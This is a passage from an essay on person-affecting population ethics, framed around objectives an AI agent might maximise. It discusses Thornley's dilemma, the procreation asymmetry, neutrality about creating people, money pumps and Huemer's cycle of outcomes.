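Changing the numbers doesn't help the narrow view. If both people would have 20, creating Amy alone is harder to defend, and if both would have 2, creating both is harder to defend. The argument also doesn't depend on naming people who don't exist yet, though one critic complained in an online debate that it does. The agent could be choosing which pairs of gametes to combine. One pair would produce a person at 1 and the other a person at 100, while combining both pairs would produce two people at 10. A narrow view would still have to accept one of the same three verdicts.

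### Thornley's dilemma for wide views

A wide view requires the agent to create Bobby in One-Shot Non-Identity, and it can give the same answer in the expanded case. Thornley objects to what wide views permit when the choices are made in sequence. Since these views are still person-affecting, they permit the agent either to create Amy or not when it is deciding only about her, and likewise for Bobby. But an agent that creates Amy and later declines to create Bobby has produced the outcome that was wrong in the one-shot case.

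Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby's creation. If someone ties the levers together, the agent can only pull both, which creates Amy, or neither, which creates Bobby. A wide view forbids pulling both. If tying the levers makes no moral difference, pulling both is also wrong when they are loose, so an agent that has pulled the left lever must leave the right one alone. If past choices make no moral difference either, the agent must leave the right lever alone whatever it did before. It is then required to create Bobby, which every person-affecting view denies.

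A defender of wide views therefore has to let the verdict depend on past choices or on whether the levers are tied. Making it depend on past choices has strange results for parents. To advise a friend on whether to have a child, you would need to know about her earlier decisions. If she once had a child with a worse life than this one would have, she must have this one too. If she once declined to have a child who would have been happier, she may not have this one, even if its life would be wonderful.

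Another response is that the agent already goes wrong when it creates Amy, because it might then create only her. That is hard to believe when Amy would have a good life and the agent could still create Bobby later, and harder still if Amy's welfare would be 99. This view would also require parents to put off having children until they could give a child the best life they could ever provide.

Thornley also considers views on which the agent acts wrongly only if it foresaw the second choice, or intended from the start not to create Bobby. Intentions affect how much we blame people, but Thornley doubts that they ever affect what is permissible.

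### Which premise to reject

A defender of the narrow view gives up least by rejecting the premise that adding a forbidden option can't make a permitted one wrong. Morgenbesser's switch is funny because cherry pie has no bearing on the choice between apple and blueberry. The chance to create both people does bear on Amy's case, because it means that she could have had 10. Some defenders add that the waiter is giving the agent new information, and that people often change their minds when they learn more. That is less convincing, since the agent learns nothing more about Amy's life at 1 or Bobby's at 100. The defence has to rest on Amy's complaint, and the defender still needs an answer about the twins. Even a complete answer would leave the designer with an agent willing to deplete resources and leave less for its successors.

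Wide views are a better prospect. Their defenders should say that tying the levers together makes a difference, because it removes the agent's options of creating both people or neither. Thornley credits Olle Risberg with a version of this reply, on which creating Amy alone is permissible if the agent could also have created both or neither, and wrong otherwise. Thornley responds with a case in which the agent has four buttons, one each for Amy alone, Bobby alone, both and neither. Risberg's version would allow the agent to press the button for Amy alone, which goes against the point of a wide view.

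A better version evaluates complete plans before the agent starts. A plan to create only Amy is wrong whenever the agent could create only Bobby, whether it would use buttons, loose levers or tied levers. The other three plans are permissible. Once Amy exists, the agent can no longer create only Bobby, so it may create Bobby or not. If it had a choice and ends up with only Amy, its mistake was failing to commit earlier to a permissible plan.

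This fits ordinary judgement fairly well. Suppose a man has two batches of sperm left, each enough for one child, and one batch would produce a child blind in one eye. If he wants only one child, using the defective batch would be senseless. But suppose the clinic tells him that the good batch is lost, and he has a child from the other. If the clinic then finds the good batch, he has done nothing wrong and can stop at one child. We can also imagine that neither Amy nor Bobby knows who would get 1 and who would get 100. They might favour creating both, neither, or only the happier one, but they would have no reason to favour creating only the less happy one.

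For this reply to work in practice, a designer would need the agent to evaluate whole plans and stick to them. An agent that judges each choice separately can take two permitted steps to a result that the wide view forbids choosing directly. If the agent can't commit to a plan, or doesn't foresee the second choice, it may end up with Amy alone.

It is also hard to explain for whose sake the agent should bind itself. Binding itself isn't better for Amy, and if it is better for Bobby, that seems to be a reason to create him in any case. This is a serious objection to the view Pummer (2024) explores in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, on which reasons depend wholly on what particular individuals could say for or against an act. But a designer who uses matching has already given up that standard, since the successors at 20 in the depletion test had nothing to gain from conservation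 either.

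## Treating bad lives differently from good ones

Under presentism and necessitarianism, an agent creates a hundred miserable workers so that ten existing people can each gain a point. Matching people across outcomes doesn't help if the agent ignores anyone left over, because the workers have no counterparts in the other option. The usual fix is to count every bad life but still ignore the good lives of contingent people. This rests on the procreation asymmetry, the claim that a bad life is a reason against creating someone, but a good life is not a reason to create them. Narveson first discussed the idea in 1967, and Jeff McMahan named it in 1981. McMahan's wording also allowed a weaker version, in which a good life is a reason to create someone, but a much weaker reason than a bad life is against it.

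Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, distinguishes a claim about reasons from a claim about value. The claim about reasons is that we have a strong reason not to create a miserable person, but no reason to create a happy one just because she would be happy. The claim about value is that creating a miserable person makes the world worse, while creating a happy one doesn't make it better. A couple deciding whether to have a child can follow the claim about reasons without any opinion on the claim about value. But a designer who gives an agent something to maximise needs the claim about value, because the agent acts only on how it ranks outcomes.

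### How many people share the intuition

Much of the case for the asymmetry is that it seems obvious. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, McMahan (2024) supposes that most people, or at least most secular people in the West, accept it. The survey evidence supports its claim about miserable lives but not its claim about happy ones.

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Participants judged it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They also thought that a population needs more happy people than unhappy people to be good overall, which suggests that they gave suffering more weight than happiness. The economist Dean Spears tested the asymmetry itself in questionnaire experiments published in 2020, and few of his respondents supported it. They tended to treat a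 child's prospect of a good life as relevant to whether to create the child. Among at least some participants in each experiment, the more reflective were more likely to do so.

These answers fit the weaker asymmetry, which McMahan now defends, better than the strict one. But the answers are poor evidence about which view is correct, because people interpret such questions differently and the wording affects their answers a good deal. Participants in the Caviola experiments even preferred adding suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average welfare, though they gave more weight to total welfare when prompted to reflect. Nobody should build that preference for adding suffering people into an objective. Still, a designer can't adopt the strict asymmetry because everyone already believes it, and has to rely on the arguments for it.

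### Why only bad lives might count

Frick sets two challenges for any defence of the asymmetry. It must explain why we have reason to benefit existing people, for instance by saving their lives, but no reason to benefit possible people by giving them good lives. It must also explain why we have reason not to create someone if her life would be bad for her, but no reason to create her if it would be good for her.

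Frick points out that we have weighty reasons to benefit people who already exist. Even if harming people is generally worse than failing to benefit them, that difference can't explain why we would have no reason to benefit people by creating them.

The oldest defence of the asymmetry is that if we create a miserable child, the child will have a justified complaint against us, but if we don't create a happy child, nobody exists to complain. Thornley finds this defence deeply appealing but incomplete, because the asymmetry doesn't settle what to do when we could create several people, or when creating someone would affect existing people.

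Timothy Sprigge objected that a happy child would have reason to be grateful, just as a miserable one would have reason to complain. Pummer considers a similar objection, that person-affecting views treat complaints and gratitude differently without an explanation. A defender can reply that gratitude isn't a claim on anyone, and that people can complain about not receiving a benefit only if they exist.

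That is a fair answer to Sprigge, but if only the people who exist after the choice can complain, it leads back to actualism, on which an agent's choice can determine whether that choice was right. Appealing to complaints also doesn't solve the non-identity problem, because the successors in the depletion test have none. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, tries to explain both puzzles together, because accounts that handle one often fail on the other.

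#### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick argues that presentists, necessitarians and actualists dispute whose welfare counts but all mistakenly keep the utilitarian assumption that if someone's welfare counts, we have reason to bring it about. He thinks our reasons to make people happy are conditional on their existence.

He compares creating a person to making a promise. If I promise to walk your dog tomorrow, I have a reason to walk it, and if I know I won't be able to, I have a reason not to promise. But being able to keep a promise is no reason to make one. Similarly, lacking a working oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Mount Everest, but having one is no reason to climb it.

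On Frick's account, I have a reason to ensure that if I create someone, her life is at least worth living. I can do this either by giving her such a life or by not creating her. If her life would be miserable whatever I did, I have a reason not to create her, since that is the only way to meet the condition. Once she exists, I can meet it only by making her life worth living, so I have a reason to do that. If she doesn't exist yet but could have a good life, I have no reason to create her, because not creating her meets the condition just as well. The reason must apply before I create her, or it couldn't count against creating a miserable child.

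Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, presents his theory as a middle way between narrow person-affecting theories and theories that count every possible benefit. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, think it improves on earlier accounts but explains the asymmetry only by relying on another asymmetry that it leaves unexplained. The conditional treats a miserable life as a failure but doesn't treat a happy life as better than no life, which is very close to what Frick set out to show.

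Frick anticipates the charge of circularity and gives a separate argument for the half about happy lives. He argues that a person's happiness matters because the person matters, and that she matters because of properties she has, such as the ability to choose ends. Someone who never exists has no properties, so her missing happiness is no cause for moral concern. If there had been a reason to create her, ignoring it would have been a cause for moral concern, which means there was no such reason.

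The last step is the doubtful one. If we avoid creating a miserable child, there is likewise nobody for whom the absence of misery is good, but we still have reason not to create her because of the misery her life would contain. The happiness a child's life would contain could similarly give us a reason to create her. Aaron (2022) also rejects Frick's argument and the analogies used to support the asymmetry, and *Against conditional beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions. The analogies do seem weaker than they first appear. An oxygen mask is useful because it meets a need that the climb creates, whereas a happy life seems to involve more than meeting needs that come with existing.

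#### Bader's shortened lives

In *The asymmetry*, Bader starts from the view that existence can't be compared with non-existence. It follows that creating a happy person isn't better than not creating her, and that creating a miserable person isn't worse, so Bader needs some other reason against creating the miserable person.

Bader's solution compares a miserable life with shorter versions of itself. Suppose a life gets steadily worse from its first moment. Half of it would be better than all of it, a quarter would be better still, and so on, in a series that approaches no life at all. An agent that could end the life at any time, and was committed to doing so whenever that would improve it, could never let it begin. He concludes that we shouldn't start something whose effects we should completely prevent. A happy life produces no such series, since cutting it ever shorter doesn't keep making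 it better.

Bader's view has more trouble with miserable lives that start well. If a child would have ten good years followed by forty terrible ones, an agent able to end the life at any time would let it begin, then end it after ten years. Bader can still condemn creating the child if he allows only two choices at each moment, ending the life then or letting it run its full length, because every shortened version is better than the full one. He also describes a more fine-grained version of his view, on which we have no reason against starting such a life, only against prolonging it past its best point. This version is hard to accept if nobody will be able to end the life.

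The argument also works only if there is no shortest possible miserable life. If there were one, the series would end there instead of approaching no life at all. Bader suggests that misery must last for some time but has no minimum length. This is less obvious for a mind running on a digital computer, because such a mind might change in discrete steps.

In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel explains how a miserable life could be worse for a person than not existing, even though a happy life isn't better for her than not existing. He starts from a similar asymmetry in the value of early death. If he is right, refusing to create the miserable workers is better for them, so the person-affecting restriction needs no extra rule about bad lives.

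A designer who finds none of these arguments convincing could still adopt the asymmetry as a safeguard. The designer would then need to judge it by how an agent that follows it behaves.

### Two ways to add up bad lives

The simplest asymmetric version of the necessitarian objective also adds every contingent life below zero:

V₁(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) over necessary people + Σ min(0, wⱼ(x)) over contingent people who live in x.

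The term min(0, wⱼ) equals a contingent person's welfare if that welfare is negative, and zero otherwise. Frick discusses a version of this view that Ben Bradley described without endorsing.

The alternative is offsetting, which lets good contingent lives cancel the badness of bad ones but never add value beyond that. The agent first adds up the welfare of all contingent people and counts the result only if it is negative:

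V₂(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) over necessary people + min(0, Σ wⱼ(x) over contingent people who live in x).

The table shows how each formula scores four outcomes. In every case the ten existing people are necessary and everyone else is contingent.

| Outcome | V₁, without offsetting | V₂, with offsetting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 existing people at 50, and nobody else | 500 | 500 |
| The same 10 at 51, and 100 workers at −5 | 10 | 10 |
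| The same 10 at 51, 100 workers at −5, and 50 extra people at 10 | 10 | 510 |
| The same 10 at 50, and a next generation of nine at 60 and one at −10 | 490 | 500 |

Both formulas lead the agent to reject the miserable workers, by 500 to 10. They do not change the necessitarian results on the other four tests, because no contingent person in those tests has a bad life.

As under the total view, the protection depends on numbers, and the agent would still create a single worker at −5 for the same benefit. Bader similarly allows large enough benefits to others to outweigh the reason against creating a miserable person. The designer could rule out the single worker by counting bad lives at triple weight (495 against 500), but this would also triple the penalty for any bad life in the next generation.

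#### Without offsetting, the agent avoids mixed populations

The next generation in the last row contains nine people with excellent lives and one whose life is slightly worse than nothing. V₁ excludes the nine people's combined 540 points but includes the one bad life, which makes the outcome 10 points worse than having no next generation. An agent maximising V₁ would therefore accept any loss of less than 10 points in existing people's welfare to prevent all ten births.

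Any large population is likely to include some miserable people, so this objective counts nearly every future generation as a loss and gives the agent a reason to bring about extinction. Bader argues that happy lives must be able to offset miserable ones when a group is added, because otherwise one miserable life would count against adding the group, however many happy people it contained.

Offsetting removes the penalty in this case. The generation's total is 530, which V₂ counts as zero, so both outcomes score 500. The agent would still prevent the births if doing so benefited existing people at all.

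Uncertainty can bring the penalty back. Suppose a child has a 99 per cent chance of a welfare of 60 and a 1 per cent chance of −10. If the agent applies V₂ to each possible result and then averages, the good result counts as 0 and the bad one as −10, so the birth has an expected value of −0.1. The good result can't offset the bad one because the two never occur together. The agent could instead average the child's welfare first, which gives 59.3, and then apply the cut-off at zero, so the birth counts as 0. Bader also lets the chance of a happy life count against the chance of a miserable one, but he admits that his account has difficulty when the number of people created is uncertain.

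#### With offsetting, happy people become a way to pay for miserable ones

The third row of the table shows a different problem with V₂. The workers have a combined welfare of −500, and 50 extra people at 10 each bring the contingent total to zero. The agent then creates all 150 newcomers because existing people gain 10 points, even though the workers are just as miserable as they would be without the extra people.

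The incentive to create happy beings therefore returns in a limited form. While the contingent total is negative, each additional happy person adds as much value as under the total view, up to the point where the total reaches zero. An agent that wants cheap labour from miserable beings has a reason to create just enough happy beings to cancel out the workers' misery. Counting good lives at half weight would only raise the number needed from 50 to 100.

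This is hard to defend on person-affecting grounds. Creating happy strangers doesn't address any complaints the workers have. And if the happy people gain nothing by existing, it is unclear why their lives should make up for anyone else's suffering.

The order of creation also matters. Under V₂, the 50 happy people's positive total offsets the workers' misery only while both groups are contingent. If the agent creates the workers first, they become necessary people, because they exist in every outcome it can still bring about. The happy people would then be the only contingent ones, and their positive total would not count. An agent that had planned to create them as compensation would no longer have a reason to do so.

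### Minimising harm

Meacham's rule, which is to choose the option with the smallest total shortfall, also produces the asymmetry. A person's shortfall, or harm, is the highest welfare that they or a counterpart would have in any outcome the agent could choose, minus the welfare they actually have. Not existing counts as zero welfare in this calculation, but people who never exist suffer no harm.

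In the miserable workers test, each worker has a welfare of −5 but would have had zero if never created, so creating the workers causes 500 points of harm. If the agent doesn't create them, the ten existing people lose a point each, which is only 10 points of harm, so it doesn't create them. Not creating a happy person harms nobody, and neither does creating her if she gets the best life available to her.

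The trouble is that most people could have had a better life at some cost to others. Suppose a woman has three options:

| Option | Her welfare | The child's welfare | Her harm | The child's harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have no child | 50 | – | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Have a child and a moderate workload | 60 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Have a child and sacrifice a great deal | 30 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

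The second option is better for her than staying childless, and the child would have an excellent life. But the child would have had 100 under the third option, so the rule counts a harm of 20 and requires her to stay childless. If the third option were unavailable, the second would harm nobody, and the rule would require her to choose it. The rule therefore takes away her freedom to have a child because she could have made greater sacrifices for it.

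Michelle Hutchinson has pointed out that this rule discourages births even when future people would have nothing bad in their lives. The bias grows with the agent's power. An AI that could devote a whole country's resources to one child might be able to give that child a welfare of 1,000. An ordinary child with a welfare of 80 would then count as harmed by 920. Existing people could also have had far more, but they exist in every option, so preventing births removes only the newcomers' shortfalls. This is why the rule also favours a small population over the larger ones in some three-option choices.

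V₁ avoids this bias because it penalises a contingent life only when its welfare is below zero. But it therefore gives the agent no reason to make contingent people's lives better than barely worth living.

### Minds made to order

An AI that creates other minds might be able to choose their temperaments as well as their number. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, consider the ethics of this through an imaginary case in which a company called OpenMind builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests and modifies her over millions of subjective years, deceiving her, erasing her memories and deleting many versions of her, until she reliably does what people want.

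Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma by creating her. It makes her for its own purposes instead of for her sake, and it can foresee that it will harm her during alignment. Those harms are far greater than those in a typical human life, and they aren't primarily for her benefit. OpenMind also can't appeal to the usual reasons for having children. A company doesn't have a life that raising a child could enrich, and because Emma might endanger humanity, creating her isn't a private matter of reproductive freedom. Since these points don't apply to most parents, one can accept them without thinking that people should stop having children.

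The asymmetry supports their conclusion if Emma's lifetime welfare is below zero, but their objections don't depend on her welfare being negative. Suppose OpenMind makes her enjoy her work so much that her life is worth living overall. Under both V₁ and V₂, her welfare then counts neither for nor against creating her, and any benefit to existing people would justify it.

In the miserable workers test, an agent with either objective could use the same method to redesign the hundred workers to be slightly happy, at 1 instead of −5, and raise its score from 10 to 510. This is a real improvement if the workers' happiness is genuine, and it is what the asymmetry is supposed to encourage. But Bradley and Saad argue that a mind built to work happily for free may still be exploited, because it never freely consented and its makers shaped the attitudes that make it willing. A designer who agrees would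 need separate limits on how the agent may create minds and for what purpose, because giving more weight to bad lives has no effect on workers at 1.

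## Why neutrality about creation does not fit a utility function

Under V₁ and V₂, creating Alice adds nothing to the score, whether her welfare is 10 or 20. Most people who accept neutrality think that creating Alice with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, but also that if she is going to exist, a welfare of 20 is better than 10. No utility function can represent both judgements if "neither better nor worse" means "equally good".

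A utility function, u, gives every outcome a number, and one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when its number is at least as high. The resulting ranking has two properties:

- Completeness: for any outcomes x and y, either x is at least as good as y or y is at least as good as x.
- Transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

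Expected utility theory adds two axioms about gambles, which Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) examines along with the earlier ones. Neutrality conflicts with the earlier axioms even when no gambles are involved.

Broome compares three outcomes to show that neutrality about creation does not fit a utility function. The outcomes differ only in whether Alice exists and how well her life goes. She never exists in World 1, has a life at welfare level 10 in World 2, and has a life at level 20 in World 3. If adding a good life is exactly as good as not adding it, then u(World 1) = u(World 2) and u(World 1) = u(World 3), so u(World 2) = u(World 3). But Worlds 2 and 3 contain the same people, and World 3 is better for Alice and worse for nobody, so u(World 3) must be higher than u(World 2).

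Broome concludes that if neutrality means equal goodness, at most one level of welfare can be neutral. But the intuition covers a range of levels, from lives barely worth living to very good ones. A designer could settle for a single neutral level, ν, and score each outcome by summing wᵢ − ν over everyone in it, where wᵢ is person i's welfare. This is a utility function, but it isn't neutral about most lives. With ν at 10, the agent has a reason to create Alice at 20. It would also rather add ten people at −5, which lowers the score by 150, than a hundred people at 5, which lowers it by 500. Philosophers call this kind of result the sadistic conclusion.

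Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that training the agent on human judgements doesn't remove such conflicts if its output is still a complete ranking. If people judge World 1 equal to both World 2 and World 3, but World 3 better than World 2, no utility function fits all three judgements.

### The money pump

An agent could keep all three judgements by comparing outcomes two at a time, as comparativism does. Alice then does not count in any comparison with World 1, but she counts in full when the agent compares World 2 with World 3. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described how to exploit such an agent in *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The agent starts in World 1 and accepts three trades.

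| Trade | Payment | Why the agent accepts | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. World 1 to World 2 | Receives $0.01 | Creating Alice is neutral, so the cent decides | +$0.01 |
| 2. World 2 to World 3 | Pays $1.00 | Alice exists either way and will be happier | −$0.99 |
| 3. World 3 to World 1 | Receives $0.01 | Not creating Alice is neutral, so the cent decides | −$0.98 |

The agent is back in World 1 and has lost 98 cents. Giving new lives a reduced weight doesn't necessarily prevent this. In Shah's example, a very happy life for Alice is worth 2 units, but only a tenth of that when the agent is deciding whether to create her. The agent moves to World 2 for free, pays 1 unit to make her very happy, and then accepts half a unit in exchange for not creating her.

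These are trades between plans, and all of them must happen before Alice exists. Once she is born, the agent can no longer bring about World 1, even by killing her.

Shah's sequence also requires the agent to treat each offer as the last. Suppose the agent knows about all three offers, and that refusing one ends the sequence. It can predict that it would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would lead to World 1 and a loss of 98 cents. Refusing the second leaves it in World 2 with a cent's profit. Because the agent is neutral about whether Alice exists, it compares only the money and refuses. It avoids exploitation, but Alice stays at 10, although the agent would have paid a dollar to raise her to 20 if it had known it would refuse the third trade.

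Gustafsson describes an "upfront" money pump that works on agents who plan ahead. In a version with Alice, the agent again starts in World 1, and it knows that accepting any offer ends the sequence. The offers come in this order:

1. pay 50 cents and keep World 1
2. pay 99 cents and get World 3
3. receive one cent and get World 2.

The agent would accept the third offer, because it is neutral about creating Alice and gains a cent. The second offer is therefore a choice between Alice at 20 for 99 cents and Alice at 10 with a cent's profit. The agent would accept it, because it is willing to pay the extra dollar for Alice to be at 20. The first offer then becomes a choice between World 1 for 50 cents and World 3 for 99 cents. Since the agent is neutral about creating Alice, it compares only the prices and pays 50 cents for World 1, which it could have kept for free.

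This argument assumes that the agent predicts its own choices correctly and cares only about outcomes it can still reach. Some earlier money pumps also assumed that an agent would keep trusting its own rationality after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) consider that assumption implausible in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, and the upfront version doesn't need it. An agent that could commit to refusing every offer would escape the money pump, but it would have to turn down the third offer, which it prefers to accept.

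In the comments on Shah's post, one reader replied that most of the views philosophers defend escape the original three trades:

- Presentists and necessitarians refuse the second trade, because Alice isn't alive yet and might never exist.
- Actualists can refuse the third, because if they do, Alice will be an actual person whose welfare counts.
- Someone who minimises harm refuses the first, because World 2 harms Alice when she could have had 20.

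Shah agreed, and said the argument was aimed at the intuition most people have, not at the academic literature. But the views that escape the argument have other problems. Presentism and necessitarianism have to give no value to Alice's rise from 10 to 20 when the agent plans. Minimising harm makes the verdict on World 2 depend on whether World 3 is available, which a utility function over outcomes can't represent.

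### Incomparable instead of equal

The main repair gives up completeness, the assumption that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Without it, options can be incomparable. Broome's example comes from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between looking after his mother in France and escaping to Britain to join the Free French. If the options had been exactly equal, a slightly safer route to Britain would have settled the matter, but it plausibly wouldn't have.

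Under this repair, World 1 is incomparable with World 2 and with World 3, while World 3 is still better than World 2. No contradiction follows, since being neither better nor worse isn't transitive. Both comparisons with World 1 have to be unranked, because if World 1 were equal to World 2, World 3 would be better than both. Eckersley proves more generally that when a set of judgements forms a cycle, at least two of them must be replaced with uncertainty.

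Broome finds the repair suspicious because the student's options serve different values, whereas World 3 just contains one more good life than World 1. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that one thing is better than another when we are required to prefer it. Sometimes more than one preference is permissible. If it is permissible to prefer a world with Alice and also permissible to prefer a world without her, neither is better. This explains what neutrality could mean, although a total utilitarian will deny that both preferences are permissible.

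A designer could build the repair into an objective by replacing the single neutral level with a range. The agent calculates

V_ν(x) = Σ (wᵢ(x) − ν), summed over everyone who ever lives in x,

for every ν in the range. It ranks one outcome above another only if the first scores higher at every level. If some levels favour one outcome and some favour the other, the two are unranked. The table applies this to the five tests with a neutral range from 0 to 100.

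| Test | Score of B minus score of A | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Costly creation | 900 − 100ν | Unranked |
| 2. Replacement | 500 − 10ν | Unranked |
| 3. Miserable workers | −490 − 100ν | A is better |
| 4. Depletion | −290 | A is better |
| 5. No successors | −490 + 10ν | Unranked |

This improves on presentism, which permits both the miserable workers and the depletion. It also removes the total view's reason to kill and replace people, but it doesn't imply that doing so is worse.

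The results depend on the width of the neutral range. If it runs only from 0 to 20, replacement scores at least 300 points higher at every level, because the newcomers' lives at 80 are well above the range. A wider range prevents this but leaves more outcomes unranked.

### Greedy neutrality

The failure to condemn replacement is an example of what Broome calls "greedy" neutrality. When neutrality means incomparability, combining a bad change with a neutral one can give a result that is not bad, though we would expect it to be.

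This example has four outcomes involving an existing man and a woman who may or may not exist. Every welfare level is within the neutral range.

| Outcome | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | – |
| Q | 50 | 10 |
| R | 40 | 40 |
| S | 40 | – |

R costs the man 10 points compared with P and adds a woman whose existence is supposed to be neutral, so R should be worse than P. But R is better than Q, because the woman gains 30 points, the man loses only 10, and the result is more equal. If P were better than R, it would also be better than Q, and adding the woman at 10 would make the world worse, which contradicts neutrality. So P isn't better than R.

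R isn't better than P either. P is better than S, since the man has 50 instead of 40. If R were better than P, it would also be better than S, so adding the woman at 40 would have improved the world, contrary to neutrality. P and R are therefore incomparable, which means the man's loss doesn't make the world worse if the woman is also created.

Adding more people can keep larger losses from making an outcome worse. In one of Rabinowicz's examples, Adam's welfare falls from 30 to 3 and Eve's from 40 to 3, while a hundred people are added at 3. The result is incomparable with the world in which Adam and Eve keep what they had. Rabinowicz admits that this case is less compelling, because it has to assume that many small gains to the added people can outweigh two large losses. Adding people can also cancel benefits. If Eve's welfare rises from 1 to 2 and someone else comes into existence at 1,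 the change is no longer an improvement.

Broome's main practical example is global warming, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people. It will also change who has children and how many, which will affect every later generation. If a whole range of lives is neutral in value, a population change this large may mean that the deaths no longer make the outcome worse. The same goes for any tax or education policy that affects births. Broome thinks this is absurd and gives up that idea, but he leaves open that neutrality may still hold as a claim about our moral responsibilities.

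Rabinowicz replies that the objection relies on two senses of "neutral". A change that is neutral because it leaves the value of the world exactly as it was shouldn't cancel anything. But adding a person is neutral only in the sense that it makes the world neither better nor worse, which doesn't imply that the addition can be ignored when other things change too.

He adds that Broome's own theory has the same problem. Broome accepts a single neutral level but thinks its exact value is vague. In the Adam and Eve example, the crowded world is better if the level is 1 (204 against 68) and worse if it is 3 (0 against 64). Broome must therefore say that it is indeterminate which world is better, and he concedes that this makes choosing just as difficult.

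Rabinowicz seems right about the definition, and right that Broome's theory is no more useful in practice. But a designer wanted neutrality so that the agent would ignore the newcomers and still count the loss to existing people, and incomparability doesn't provide that.

### What an optimiser does with unranked options

An agent that chooses the highest-scoring option needs an extra rule when its options can't be ranked. The simplest rule permits any option unless another is better. In the costly creation, replacement and no successors cases, it permits both options, so something other than this rule must determine whether people live, die or come into existence.

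Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and treating the options as equally good, and thinks none of them is ideal. Their effects on the five tests are quite different:

- Doing nothing favours whatever happens by default. It keeps the successors in test 5 if they will be born anyway, but not if the agent has to create them.
- Choosing at random leads the agent to kill and replace everyone half the time. Over ten independent choices of this kind, it would do so at least once with a probability of about 99.9 per cent.
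- Treating the options as equal lets any small side benefit decide, as the cent does in the first and third trades.
- Asking a human leaves the choice to people who already exist. Eckersley notes that learning values by pooling existing people's preferences may already commit a system to a more person-affecting view.

Even an agent that follows a permissive rule can end up with a worse result through a series of permitted steps. An agent that plans World 3 may switch to World 1, because the two are unranked, and then to World 2 for the same reason. Alice then has 10 instead of the 20 she would have had in World 3. The agent can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down, but then whether it may create Alice at 10 depends on its past choices.

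Eckersley also considers giving the agent probabilities over complete rankings, so that it always has something to act on, but this doesn't preserve neutrality. Any complete ranking that puts World 3 above World 2 must also put World 3 above World 1, or World 1 above World 2, or both. The probabilities of those two orderings therefore add up to at least 100 per cent, so the agent must give at least 50 per cent probability either to the claim that creating Alice at 20 is an improvement or to the claim that creating her at 10 makes things worse.

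The most natural extra rule for a person-affecting view is to choose whichever unranked option is best for existing people. This rule works well on the five tests. As under presentism, the agent refuses to create people when this would make existing people worse off, and it refuses to replace existing people. But it still rejects the miserable workers and the depletion. It lets the population end in test 5, which a strict defender of neutrality would accept.

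But this rule also brings back the money pump. World 1 and World 2 are unranked, so the agent accepts the first trade to gain a cent. World 3 is better than World 2 at every neutral level, so the agent pays the dollar to move there. World 3 and World 1 are unranked, so it returns to World 1 for another cent. The designer could instead have the agent consider all three worlds together, discard World 2 because World 3 is better, and then choose World 1 over World 3 because it costs existing people less. The agent would then create Alice at 10 for a cent when World 1 is the only alternative, but not when it could also have given her 20.

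## Choosing when the verdict depends on the options available

Under most person-affecting objectives, the verdict depends on the available options, as it did for creating Alice at 10. The philosopher Michael Huemer described three outcomes that show how much this can matter.

| Outcome | Original 1 million people | 99 million newcomers | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 each | – | 100 million |
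| A+ | 101 each | 1 each | 200 million |
| Z | 3 each | 3 each | 300 million |

Suppose the original million already exist and the agent can bring about any of the three outcomes. Someone with person-affecting intuitions would probably compare them like this:

- A+ is better than A, because the original people gain a point each and the newcomers have lives worth living.
- Z is better than A+, because the same 100 million people exist in both, and in Z they have more welfare in total and share it equally.
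- A is better than Z, because the original people would have 97 points less in Z, and creating newcomers with good lives doesn't make up for that.

These comparisons form a cycle. Huemer uses the first two to argue for the repugnant conclusion, since if they are right and "better than" is transitive, Z must be better than A. Anyone who accepts all three comparisons can't choose by picking the best outcome, because each outcome is worse than one of the others, and so needs another way to choose.

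The same kind of cycle can arise when every life is very good. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, imagines three outcomes. In the first, Adam lives alone with a welfare of 100. In the second, he lives with Eve and Cain, and all three have 105. In the third, Adam has 95 and the other two have 125. The second outcome is better than the first for Adam, and the third has more total welfare than the second for the same three people. But the first is better than the third for Adam, the only person who exists in both.

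### What each rule selects

Necessitarianism counts only the original million, because nobody else exists in all three outcomes. They have 100 each in A, 101 in A+ and 3 in Z, so the agent chooses A+. Presentism gives the same answer. The newcomers get 1 each when they could have had 3 in Z, but neither view counts their welfare.

The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed a rule that avoids this result. One version of it has two steps:

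1. Eliminate any outcome that is worse than another outcome with the same number of people.
2. From those that remain, choose the one that is best for necessary people.

The first step eliminates A+, because Z has the same number of people and is better. That leaves A and Z, and A is better for the original million, so the agent chooses A.

The thought behind the rule is that A+ is unfair to the newcomers if the agent could have chosen Z. Once everyone existed, they could all agree that Z would have been the better choice. If the original people stay with A, they each give up a point compared with A+, and nobody else exists to complain. The newcomers' complaint about A+ depends only on Z having been available when the agent chose. This answers the objection that nobody could switch from A+ to Z later, since the welfare figures cover whole lives.

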